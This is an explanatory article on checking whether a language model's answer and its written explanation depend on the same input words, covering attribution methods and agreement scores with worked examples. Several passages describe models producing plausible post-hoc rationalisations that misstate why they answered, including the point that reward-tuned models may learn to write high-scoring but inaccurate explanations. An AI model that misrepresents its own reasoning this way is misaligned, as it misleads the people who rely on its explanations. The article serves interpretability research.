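# Whether a Model's Answer and Its Explanation Rest on the Same Input Evidence, and How to Measure the Mismatch

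## What it means for an answer and its explanation to rest on the same evidence

Large language models can answer a question and then, on request, write a few sentences justifying the answer. The words of the question that influenced the answer may differ from those that influenced the justification. Researchers estimate the two sets of influences separately and compare them, and in models that also take images, they do the same with regions of the picture. The comparison matters because people read a model's explanation as an account of why it gave its answer, even though it may not be one.

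*Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mismatch with an example question about conferences. The prompt contains the words "NLP" (natural language processing) and "best", and the model's answer depends heavily on "NLP". One explanation also depends heavily on "NLP", so it is consistent with the answer. Another depends on "best" instead. Someone who read only the text of this second explanation might find nothing wrong with it, because the mismatch is in which part of the prompt shaped the text.

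That example is a drawing, but the same researchers also measured real cases. They gave a multiple-choice commonsense question to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024, and it chose "windy". The words "sails" and "windy" influenced that choice most. The researchers then sampled explanations from the model. The explanation that best matched the answer was that wind fills sails, and it depended on much the same words. The worst match shifted the emphasis to "calm seas". Even the best match was loose. It scored 0.25 and the worst scored 0.08, on a scale where 1 means the answer and explanation rank the question's words identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

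The *answer* is the label, option or short reply that the model gives, also called the decision or the prediction. The *explanation*, or rationale, is the free text that the model writes to justify the answer. An *attribution* is a list of numbers, one per input token (a word or a fragment of a word) or image patch, that estimate how much each contributed to a given output. A positive number means that the token or patch made the output more probable, and a negative number means less probable. Since each attribution is for a particular output, one question yields an *answer attribution* and an *explanation attribution*, which can be quite different.

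### One token at a time

A language model writes by repeating a single operation. It takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, and picks one. The new token joins the text, and the operation runs again until the model produces a marker that ends its reply. Each generated token is thus both an output and an input, as Nguyen (2026) stresses in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. When a model answers first and explains afterwards, the probability of the whole reply splits into two factors:

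*p*(answer, explanation | question) = *p*(answer | question) × *p*(explanation | question, answer)

The question appears in both factors, but they need not depend on the same words in it. The model computes the answer from the question alone, then computes the explanation from the question and the answer. If the answer is "windy", a model trained on a lot of writing about boats can produce a sensible sentence about wind and sails from that one word, with little further use of the question.

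The text a model has already written measurably affects what it writes next. Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, another small open model from 2024, answer 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each, and computed how much each part of the context contributed to each next token. The tokens the model had already written received 29% of the total attribution, slightly more than the question's 25%. Most explanations are much longer than 16 tokens, so their later words have even more generated text to depend on.

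A *post-hoc explanation* is written after the answer, with the answer already in the model's context. A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that the model writes before the answer. With a chain of thought, the model generates the reasoning from the question alone, then generates the answer from the question and the reasoning together. The answer can then draw on the stated reasons, but it can also still depend directly on the question, so putting the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that both rest on the same evidence.

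*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) shows how much a stated reason can leave out. On a set of commonsense questions, a model that saw only a human-written explanation and the answer options chose correctly 68.63% of the time, while a model that also saw the question reached 80.84%. Both models were very small by present standards, at 220 million parameters, but the gap comes largely from the explanations, which people wrote to accompany a question rather than replace it. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith add that a model that has to explain before it answers must, in effect, choose an answer first to have something to explain.

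### Models trained to give reasons

The question of whether an answer and its explanation share evidence grew out of work between 2018 and 2020, when researchers began training models to produce labels and reasons together. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) started from about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each consisting of a premise and a hypothesis. The task was to say whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers highlighted the words they considered essential to the correct label and then wrote a sentence of explanation. In one example, the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the worker's explanation points out that holding a stick uses the hands.

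One of their models predicted a label and then wrote an explanation that began from the label word. Its label accuracy was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. But when the researchers checked the correctly labeled items among the first 100 in the test set, they judged only about 35% of the explanations correct.

The model's training objective was a weighted sum of two errors, one for the label and one for the explanation. Each error measures how far the model's output departs from what a person wrote. Neither constrains which input words the output depends on, so a model could do well on both while using different parts of the sentence pair for each. Wiegreffe and colleagues make the same point about large networks in general, arguing that one with spare capacity could learn to label and to imitate human explanations equally well without relying on shared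 information.

Another experiment from the *e-SNLI* paper shows why a model might use different evidence for its label and its explanation. Labels in this dataset are partly guessable from the hypothesis alone, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained networks that never saw the premise. One predicted 66 of the first 100 labels correctly. Another, trained to write explanations, produced only about 7 correct ones for the same items. This shows that a shortcut can be enough for the label and nearly useless for the explanation, so a model trained on both tasks could use the shortcut for the label and read the premise for the explanation. The experiment doesn't show a single model doing this, because the labels and explanations came from separate networks.

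*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), a Google paper, then made the training recipe very simple. It put the word "explain" in front of the input to a general text-to-text model and trained the model to write the label followed by "explanation:" and a reason. For a film review that complained about the acting, the target output was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Crowd workers saw the input, the label and the explanation, and judged whether the explanation supported the label, which it can do regardless of how the model produced the label.

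In a passage that Wiegreffe and colleagues quote, Narang and colleagues warn that their method gives no guarantee, and that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Later authors call this *post-hoc rationalisation*, meaning a plausible justification that does not reflect what caused the answer. The term applies whether the justification comes before or after the answer, so a chain of thought can be a rationalisation too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that returns to the e-SNLI work, also leaves open how to verify that generated explanations describe the model's decision-making.

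Developers now often tune models against a reward model, a second network that scores responses. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira et al., 2026) points out that a model tuned this way can learn to write whatever explanation gets a high score, whether or not it is accurate.

### Faithful, plausible, self-consistent

The crowd workers in the *WT5?!* study were judging *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. *Faithfulness* is whether the explanation accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Most later work draws this distinction as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) do in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They suspect that a persuasive explanation that is wrong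 about the model leaves the judge worse placed than no explanation would. Their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness is text generators trained on human-written explanations.

Researchers can easily test plausibility by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to test. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as evidence of faithfulness because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than classify explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

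Researchers therefore settle for measuring something they can observe, *self-consistency*, which is agreement among a model's own outputs or among the inputs that those outputs depend on. It is a weaker property than faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, reviewed the existing tests of faithfulness and concluded that they all measured self-consistency. Most of those tests edit the input or the reasoning text and check how the output changes. A model's outputs can stay consistent under such tests even when its explanation is false. Parcalabescu and Frank say that their own measure, which compares attributions, also tests self-consistency, though they argue that it comes somewhat closer to the model's internal workings.

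Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reviews the field and finds it still unclear whether current metrics capture faithfulness, self-consistency or some narrower property. There is less doubt that explanations can be unfaithful. *Faithful Serum* (2026) reports that in tests with counterfactuals, or altered versions of the input, model-written explanations often failed to reflect the evidence behind the decision.

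### The central claim

Researchers compare attributions because, if an explanation reports what drove the answer, the inputs that mattered for the answer should also matter for the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this property feature importance agreement. It requires that tokens important for the label also be important for the explanation, and vice versa. Parcalabescu and Frank require that the input tokens contribute "similarly" to the two outputs. Neither paper specifies how similar the contributions must be.

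Both treat the condition as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They argue for this claim but do not prove it. If it is true, a clear mismatch counts against an explanation, while a match only removes one reason for doubt. A match is weak evidence because, as Parcalabescu and Frank explain, the model may compute the answer and the explanation through separate internal routes, perhaps without even sharing parameters, and still start from the same words.

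*e-SNLI* gives two examples in which the same explanation, "A woman is a person", correctly supports opposite labels. When the premise puts a woman in the park, the explanation supports "entailment" if the hypothesis puts a person there, and "contradiction" if the hypothesis denies that any person is there. The words "woman" and "person" would matter for the explanation in both cases, and very likely for both labels. So we can know which words an output depends on without knowing what the model did with them.

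### The steps of the comparison

1. Put the question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask the model to explain, with the question and its answer still in the context. It helps to sample several explanations, as Admoni and colleagues do with five per question, because explanations of one answer can differ widely in what they depend on.
3. Compute the answer attribution, which gives one number for each token of the question.
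4. Compute the explanation attribution over the same tokens. An explanation has many tokens and each has its own attribution, so these have to be combined into a single list. The answer and the request for an explanation also influence the text, but they lie outside the original question and drop out of the comparison.
5. Score the *attribution agreement*, meaning how similar the two lists are by a stated measure. Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP, for instance, runs from -1 to 1.
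6. Check the measurement itself. Attributions are estimates, and two reasonable methods can rank the same words differently.
7. Decide what a low score shows. It may point to rationalisation, but a poor attribution method can produce one as well.

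## Obtaining the two attributions

Computing the answer attribution and the explanation attribution requires choosing the prompts, the tokens, the quantity to explain, the attribution method, and how to combine the explanation's many tokens. Any of these choices can change the final agreement score even when the model stays the same.

### Eliciting the answer and the explanation

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) give a good example of a pair of prompts in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They used it to build the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank (PSCB), which links more than 85,000 answers to 428,000 explanations and their attributions. The answers, including the "windy" example, come from two small Llama models from 2024.

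The first prompt contains a multiple-choice question, an instruction to choose the most plausible answer, and the lettered options. The model should reply with only the letter and text of its chosen option, such as "D. windy". The second prompt repeats the first, adds the model's answer, and asks "Why did you make that choice? Explain briefly." It ends with an instruction to rely only on the information in the question and the options.

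Repeating the first prompt word for word gives both runs the same question tokens in the same order, so the two lists line up without any matching. Supplying the answer as text keeps it fixed while the model writes its five explanations of up to 400 tokens each.

The wording of the prompts and the format of the answer can both affect the scores. The closing instruction probably pushes explanations toward the language of the question, so a bare "why?" might give different results. If the model replies "D. windy", it can copy "windy" from the list of options once it has written "D". Masking "windy" in that list would therefore make the reply less probable even if the word had played no part in the choice of D. A researcher can avoid this by attributing only the letter.

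The software should also stay the same throughout. PSCB's two attribution methods ran on different implementations of the same Llama weights, with decoding differences that Admoni and colleagues describe as minor. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the larger model's accuracy was 71.11% with one implementation and 66.51% with the other, so the two methods were applied to somewhat different sets of answers.

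### Choosing the shared tokens

The comparison covers only tokens that appear in both runs. Some of these, such as the markers at the start and end of a user's turn, have no content. A model may depend on such markers whatever it is writing, so including them could make unrelated outputs look alike. PSCB treats them as "skip tokens", which the researchers hold fixed while altering the rest of the prompt and leave out of the comparison. The main text gives punctuation as an example of a skip token, but according to the appendix it stayed in for the main experiments, so anyone reproducing the scores should check the code.

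Instruction words, such as "choose the most plausible answer", are a harder case because they are ordinary language but are the same in every prompt. PSCB's skip list does not include them. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider prompt templates usually irrelevant and let the user mark them as not of interest. Excluding instruction words seems the better default here, because a constant instruction cannot distinguish one question from another.

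Leaving the answer out of the comparison can hide a large share of the attribution. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much attribution intermediate text can receive. They had Qwen3 8B, a small open model from 2025, retrieve several facts from a long document, then attributed its final answer to all the preceding text. The model's reasoning text received about 80% of the attribution, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. When the model answered directly, 26% of the key input words ranked in the top 10% of input tokens by attribution, compared with below 10% when it reasoned first.

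They tested reasoning that comes before an answer, but an explanation that follows an answer has the same structure, with the answer as the intermediate text. Suppose the answer word receives 95% of an explanation's attribution, "sails" receives 3% and "calm" receives 2%. If researchers remove the answer word and rescale the rest to 100%, "sails" has 60% and "calm" has 40%. If the answer's own attribution is also 60% and 40%, the two match perfectly, even though the explanation barely depends on either word. Researchers should record the answer word's share before removing it.

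### Choosing the quantity to explain

Every attribution method explains a single number, so the researcher has to reduce each output to one. The usual way is to measure the probability the model assigns to the recorded text under different versions of the prompt, without generating any new text.

For an output of one token, the number can be the token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the token's *logit*, which is the raw score from which the model computes the probability. To get the probability, the model takes the exponential of the token's logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials of all tokens' logits. A token's logit can therefore rise while its probability falls, if the logits of other tokens rise more.

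For a longer output, such as an explanation, the standard choice is the summed log-probability of the sequence:

SLP(*x*, *y*) = Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the output tokens. For a post-hoc explanation, *x* includes the answer and the request to explain. PSCB uses this sum for both outputs, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses it for multi-token targets. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide the sum by the number of output tokens. For most methods, this scales all of an output's scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which words rank highest.

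The choice between probabilities and log-probabilities has more effect. Suppose hiding part of the question lowers one explanation token's probability from 0.9 to 0.45 and another's from 0.9 to 0.0001. The second drop is twice the first in probability, but about 13 times the first in log-probability (9.1 against 0.69). A summed log-probability thus gives great weight to tokens the model could hardly have written without the question. Many of these will be names and phrases copied from it, so an explanation attribution may partly measure how much the explanation quotes the question.

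Another option is to explain why the model preferred its answer to a particular rival. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, attribute the difference between two logits:

Δℓ = ℓ(chosen token) − ℓ(rival token)

The difference between the two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because both log-probabilities contain the same sum of exponentials, which cancels. Parts of the prompt that raise both logits equally also cancel. For example, a word that only signals "reply with a letter" would raise the logits of A, B, C and D alike and get a score near zero, while a word that favors D over B would keep its score.

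This approach suits multiple-choice answers, where the second most probable letter is an obvious rival, but not explanations, because the model could have written countless other things. Even for single tokens, rivals can be hard to find. Tan and colleagues looked for a rival token that would put a failed response back on a correct path, and found clean pairs for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

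A researcher could still use a contrast for the answer and a plain log-probability for the explanation, but some of the disagreement might then come from the two targets being different. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) similarly requires that attribution methods explain the same function of the input when they are compared, because a difference between methods could otherwise reflect a difference in what they explain. The log-probability is the simplest quantity that works for both the answer and the explanation.

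### Choosing an attribution method

A *gradient* is the rate at which the output score changes when an input changes very slightly. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so each number has its own gradient. A common method scores a token by multiplying each number in its embedding by that number's gradient and adding up the products.

Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, but researchers usually want to know what would happen if a word were absent. Suppose the probability of an answer follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as evidence for it accumulates. With 8 units of evidence, the probability is 0.9997 and the gradient is only about 0.0003, yet removing all the evidence would lower the probability to 0.5. A confident model can therefore produce small gradients for the words that made it confident.

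*Integrated gradients* address this by measuring the gradient at many points between a blank baseline and the real input. If *e* is the real input, *e′* is the baseline and *F* is the output score, the attribution of input number *i* is:

IGᵢ = (*e*ᵢ − *e′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*/∂*e*ᵢ at the point *e′* + α(*e* − *e′*)] dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The attributions add up to *F*(*e*) − *F*(*e′*), the total change in the score. Software approximates the integral with an average over a fixed number of steps. *Layer integrated gradients*, the version in PSCB, applies this procedure at a chosen layer of the network. The points along the path blend real and blank embeddings and correspond to no actual text, but the method assumes that the model's behavior there is informative.

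*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients. It hides random sets of tokens, records the output score for each altered prompt, and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which tokens are present. The weights in the formula are the attributions:

weights = argmin over *w* of Σᵢ π(*z*ᵢ) × (*w* · *z*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ)² + λ*R*(*w*)

For altered prompt *i*, *z*ᵢ is a list of ones and zeros showing which tokens are present, and *S*ᵢ is the resulting score. The function π determines how much each altered prompt counts, usually giving more weight to those close to the original. The last term penalizes large or numerous weights. LIME assumes that each token adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so it is less accurate when one word's effect depends on another, as with "not" and "windy".

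PSCB used 500 altered prompts per output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that 5 or 10 altered prompts per attributed unit can give good results if each hides only a few units. That is 400 to 800 for an 80-token prompt, so PSCB's 500 looks reasonable for short questions. However, standard LIME often hides many tokens at once, so this finding may not apply to it.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. In this case the players are tokens and the payoff is the output score. The Shapley value of token *j* is its average effect when it joins groups of other tokens:

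φⱼ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of tokens that excludes *j*. *N* is the total number of tokens, |*S*| is the number of tokens in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the tokens in *S* are visible. The first bracket weights each set so that every order of adding the tokens counts equally.

In a prompt with two words of interest, "sails" and "blowing", the probability of the answer might be 0.2 with neither word visible, 0.6 with "sails" alone, 0.3 with "blowing" alone and 0.9 with both. "Sails" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. "Blowing" adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.7, the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. This is the *efficiency property*: the score with no tokens visible plus all the Shapley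 values equals the score with every token visible.

Parcalabescu and Frank chose Shapley values for CC-SHAP largely because of such properties. Exact values require a score for every set of tokens, and a 60-token question has more than a billion billion sets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact values is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. KernelSHAP, a common solution, samples some of the sets and estimates the values with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

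CC-SHAP samples 2*N* + 1 sets, or 121 for a 60-token question. That is about two per token, well below the 5 or 10 that Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest for their LIME-like method, so individual CC-SHAP attributions may be noisy. The same 2026 survey also warns that Shapley values are sensitive to correlated inputs and to the choice of *v*. That choice includes how to hide a token. PSCB's LIME runs replace it with a padding token, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues delete the text.

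*Layer-wise relevance propagation* passes the output score backward through the network to the input tokens. At each layer, the method divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it. The relevance of a unit that fed into several others is the sum of the shares passed back from them. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many operations with no obvious way to divide the score, so the method needs a separate rule for each. AttnLRP, the version that Tan and colleagues use, has these rules but drops the strict requirement that each layer's relevance add up to the same total.

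| Method | Main assumption | Cost for one output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope at the real input predicts the effect of removing a token | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Blends of real and blank inputs are informative | One forward and one backward pass per step (25 steps in PSCB) |
| LIME | Token effects add up | One forward pass per altered prompt (500 in PSCB) |
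| Shapley values | Scores for prompts with many missing words are meaningful | Up to 2ᴺ forward passes, or 2*N* + 1 samples in CC-SHAP |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The rules for dividing relevance reflect each operation | One forward and one modified backward pass |

Transformers also produce *attention weights*, which show how strongly each position in the text reads from every earlier position and can be used as attributions. Admoni and colleagues call attention-based methods "simple but often unreliable". One reason, shown by the equations in Pan and colleagues, is that a token's contribution through attention is its weight multiplied by a vector computed from the token's content. A token with a smaller weight can therefore contribute more: a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.05. Information also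 moves through other parts of the network, and after a few layers each position contains a mixture of many tokens. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that attention weights can still add meaningful information to other explanation methods, including Shapley values.

For a few hundred short questions, Shapley values are a good choice because their sum has a clear meaning, though a larger sample than CC-SHAP's would be safer. For tens of thousands of questions, LIME, layer integrated gradients or relevance propagation are more practical. The answer and the explanation need the same attribution method and baseline. Running at least two methods is worthwhile because they often disagree about which words matter.

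### Reducing an explanation to one list

PSCB gets a single list directly, by attributing the summed log-probability of the whole explanation at once. CC-SHAP attributes each token separately. It then converts each token's Shapley values into ratios by dividing by the sum of their absolute values:

*r*ⱼᵗ = φⱼᵗ / Σᵢ |φᵢᵗ|

The ratio *r*ⱼᵗ is question token *j*'s share of the influence on explanation token *t*, and it is negative if the influence was negative. Token *j*'s final score is the average of these ratios over all the explanation tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank normalise this way because raw Shapley values depend on the size of the prediction and on the other text in the prompt, which would make the answer and the explanation hard to compare.

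The two approaches can give opposite results. The invented numbers below show how two question words influence three tokens of an explanation:

| Explanation token | Influence of "sails" | Influence of "calm" | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wind" | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| "the" | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| "of" | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| Sum of influences, as shares | 1.81 | 0.25 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
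| Average of ratios | | | 0.38 and 0.62 |

Summing gives "sails" 88% of the influence, while averaging the ratios gives "calm" 62%. The word "wind" depends heavily on the question, but in the average it counts no more than "the" or "of", which the model could have written from grammar alone. The question's influence on those two words is so small that it could easily be sampling error. Dividing by a total close to zero turns any such error into large ratios. Explanations contain many function words, so the distortion can be substantial.

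Summing the raw influences is equivalent to averaging the ratios, with each explanation token weighted by its total dependence on the question. This gives function words little weight, but a few tokens can dominate the list, especially copied words whose log-probability drops sharply when the question is hidden. Summing still seems the better default if the researcher checks whether one or two tokens account for most of the result.

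*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) computes an attribution for each generated token, then averages these within pairs of sentences to score how much each earlier sentence influences each later one. Applied to an explanation, this could show that the first sentence draws on the same evidence as the answer while the second does not. A single list of attributions for the whole explanation would hide this difference.

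Rescaling also discards how much the explanation depends on the question overall. Summing a token's Shapley values before rescaling recovers this, because the efficiency property makes them add up to the difference between the token's score with the question visible and its score with the question hidden. If hiding the whole question barely changes the explanation's probability, the explanation's attributions are mostly noise, and the agreement score compares the answer's attributions with that noise.

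### Computing costs and long outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP takes around 4 minutes per example. They limited their tests to 100 examples per task and used open models released by 2023, with up to 40 billion parameters. At 4 minutes each, PSCB's 85,000 answers would take about 236 days of continuous computing, even with only one explanation per answer.

PSCB needed six attributions per question, one for the answer and five for the explanations. That comes to 3,000 altered prompts per question with LIME, or 150 steps with layer integrated gradients, where each step takes a forward and a backward pass. The researchers used A100 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory.

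Attribution takes much more computation when a model writes thousands of tokens. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours for one output of 5,000 tokens, because the usual approach repeats the calculation for every output token. HETA reuses some computation between tokens, but the total still grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, handles the whole output together. A token's contribution through attention is a weight multiplied by a vector, and the vector is the same whichever later token attends to it. FlashTrace therefore adds up the weights first and computes each vector once. For an output of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative they tested took over 38 minutes. On a reasoning benchmark, it took 0.72 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for a full token-by-token calculation,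 but did 6% to 10% worse on tests of attribution quality.

FlashTrace has two features that matter for comparing answers with explanations. Its scores are never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports an output from one that opposes it. It also traces influence back through intermediate text. After a first pass, it takes the share that the intermediate text absorbed and passes it on to the inputs that shaped that text:

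final score = direct score + (absorbed share × score from the second pass)

This is useful for finding the original source of a conclusion, but when the intermediate text is the answer, the second pass produces something close to the answer attribution itself. If the answer received 90% of the explanation's attribution, about 90% of the explanation's final list would be a copy of the answer's list, and the two would agree almost automatically. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a method for models that also take images, raises the same concern because it counts both direct and indirect contributions. Only the direct scores are suitable for measuring what the explanation takes from the question beyond the answer.

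*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked, then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens in one backward pass. For each operation, this pass replaces the ordinary gradient, which is the slope at a single point, with the slope of the straight line between the operation's values in the two runs. Multiplying this slope by the change in input gives the exact change in output, so the token scores, which can be positive or negative, add up to the full change in log-probability.

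To use DeltaTrace for this comparison, a researcher would mask the question twice, first with the answer as the target and then with the explanation as the target and the answer left in place. The total change in log-probability would also show how much the explanation depends on the question. Liang and colleagues measured a runtime of 11.4 seconds for 16 examples on Qwen3 8B, about 0.7 seconds each, with a peak of 18.8 GB of memory. In tests that mask the highest-scoring tokens and track how quickly the response becomes less probable, DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of 13 tasks. It did worse than FlashTrace on the other three, which required looking up several keys at once. All 13 tasks involved retrieval or reasoning, so its accuracy on post-hoc explanations has yet to be tested.

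Other recent work also reduces the computation needed. *DePass* (2025) computes token attributions from a single forward pass that keeps each token's contribution separate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues first compute attributions for paragraphs or sentences, then for phrases and words only within the parts that matter most. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) chooses each alteration of the prompt based on the responses so far, instead of drawing them all at random.

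Many of these methods need access to a model's internals, or at least to its token probabilities, which companies often do not provide for their strongest models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead have the model write a new response to each altered prompt, and they replace the log-probability with a score for how similar the new response is to the original. Some of these scores gave attributions close to those from log-probabilities. This approach should work better for short answers than for explanations, whose wording can vary between samples even when the prompt stays the same.

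Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a separate network on a closed model's prompts and responses. The trained network estimates which prompt sentences influenced a response without querying the closed model again. It scores whole sentences, which is too coarse for a one-sentence question. It also learns which prompts and responses tend to occur together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational rather than causal. A fluent rationalisation that stays on topic could therefore appear well grounded in the prompt.

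## Scoring how far the two attributions agree

The answer and the explanation now each have a list of attributions over the same question tokens. An agreement measure turns the two lists into a single number. Researchers mostly use cosine similarity, rank correlation, or the overlap between the most important tokens. Each discards some information in the lists, so they can give very different scores for the same pair.

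### The CC-SHAP formula

CC-SHAP compares the averaged contribution ratios that Parcalabescu and Frank compute from Shapley values. For an output of *T* tokens, question token *j* gets:

*c*ⱼ = (1/*T*) × Σₜ (φⱼᵗ / Σᵢ |φᵢᵗ|)

Doing this for the answer gives a list *A*, and doing it for the explanation gives a list *E*. The score is one minus the cosine distance between the lists. Cosine distance is itself one minus cosine similarity, so CC-SHAP is simply the cosine similarity:

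CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance(*A*, *E*) = Σⱼ *A*ⱼ*E*ⱼ / (√Σⱼ *A*ⱼ² × √Σⱼ *E*ⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the lists are proportional and −1 if one is proportional to the other with every sign reversed.

Cosine similarity doesn't change when every number in a list is scaled by the same positive factor, so dividing by Σᵢ |φᵢᵗ| has no effect on the score for a one-token answer. For an explanation, this division can distort the average if many tokens barely depend on the question. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge this in an appendix and added a check for such tokens, which they describe as very rare.

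### A loan application

In this invented example, a model reads a loan application with five inputs, answers "reject", and gives an explanation of just two tokens. The contributions are:

| Input | Answer | Explanation, token 1 | Explanation, token 2 | Explanation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Debts | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
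| Income | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Name | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The absolute values in each column add up to 1, so these are already contribution ratios. The answer depends mostly on the postcode and the explanation mostly on income.

For the cosine, multiply the two contributions of each input and add the products:

(0.50 × 0.10) + (0.20 × 0.15) + (0.15 × 0.20) + (0.10 × 0.50) + (−0.05 × 0.05) = 0.1575

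The squares in each list add up to 0.325, so the denominator is √0.325 × √0.325 = 0.325, and the cosine is 0.1575 / 0.325 = 0.48.

A cosine of 0.48 can make the agreement look stronger than it is. An explanation that depended equally on all five inputs would score 0.71, because nearly all the contributions are positive and two lists of positive numbers always have a positive cosine. *Pearson correlation* avoids this by subtracting each list's mean before computing the cosine. It gives −0.16 for the two lists that scored 0.48.

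*Spearman rank correlation* replaces each contribution with its rank and compares the ranks. If *d*ⱼ is the difference between input *j*'s two ranks and *m* is the number of inputs, then, when no ranks are tied:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σⱼ *d*ⱼ² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

The answer's attributions, from largest to smallest, are postcode, debts, age, income and name. The explanation's are income, age, debts, postcode and name. In the answer's order, the rank differences are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0, and their squares add up to 20. Spearman's rank correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 20) / (5 × 24) = 0, which suggests the two orders are unrelated.

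*Top-k overlap* is the share of the *k* most important inputs that the two lists have in common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define it as:

overlap = |top *k* of *A* ∩ top *k* of *E*| / *k*

With *k* = 1, the sets are {postcode} and {income}, and the overlap is 0. With *k* = 3, they are {postcode, debts, age} and {income, age, debts}, and the overlap is 2/3. A reader would conclude from the top-1 score alone that the explanation leaves out the main reason for the rejection, and from the top-3 score alone that it rests on mostly the same evidence as the answer. However, 2/3 is close to 0.6, the average overlap between two random sets of three inputs out of five.

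Now suppose the model had given another explanation, with contributions of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 in the order of the table. The inputs rank in the same order as they do for the answer, so Spearman is 1. The cosine is 0.24 / (0.570 × 0.474) = 0.89. The Spearman score doesn't reflect the drop in the postcode's share from 50% to 30%. It also doesn't reflect the name's change from opposing the output to supporting it, because the name ranks last in both lists.

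| Measure | Explanation led by income | Explanation led by postcode | What the measure ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.48 | 0.89 | Overall scale, and most of what happens among small contributions |
| Spearman | 0 | 1 | The size of every contribution and of the gaps between them |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 | Everything except the largest contribution |
| Top-3 overlap | 2/3 | 1 | Order within the top three, all sizes, and every other input |

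### Signed or absolute contributions

Top-k overlap usually ignores sign too, because researchers pick the top inputs by absolute attribution. With cosine and Spearman, the researcher has to choose whether to keep the signs. CC-SHAP keeps them, and *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) does the same when it applies CC-SHAP to models that also take images.

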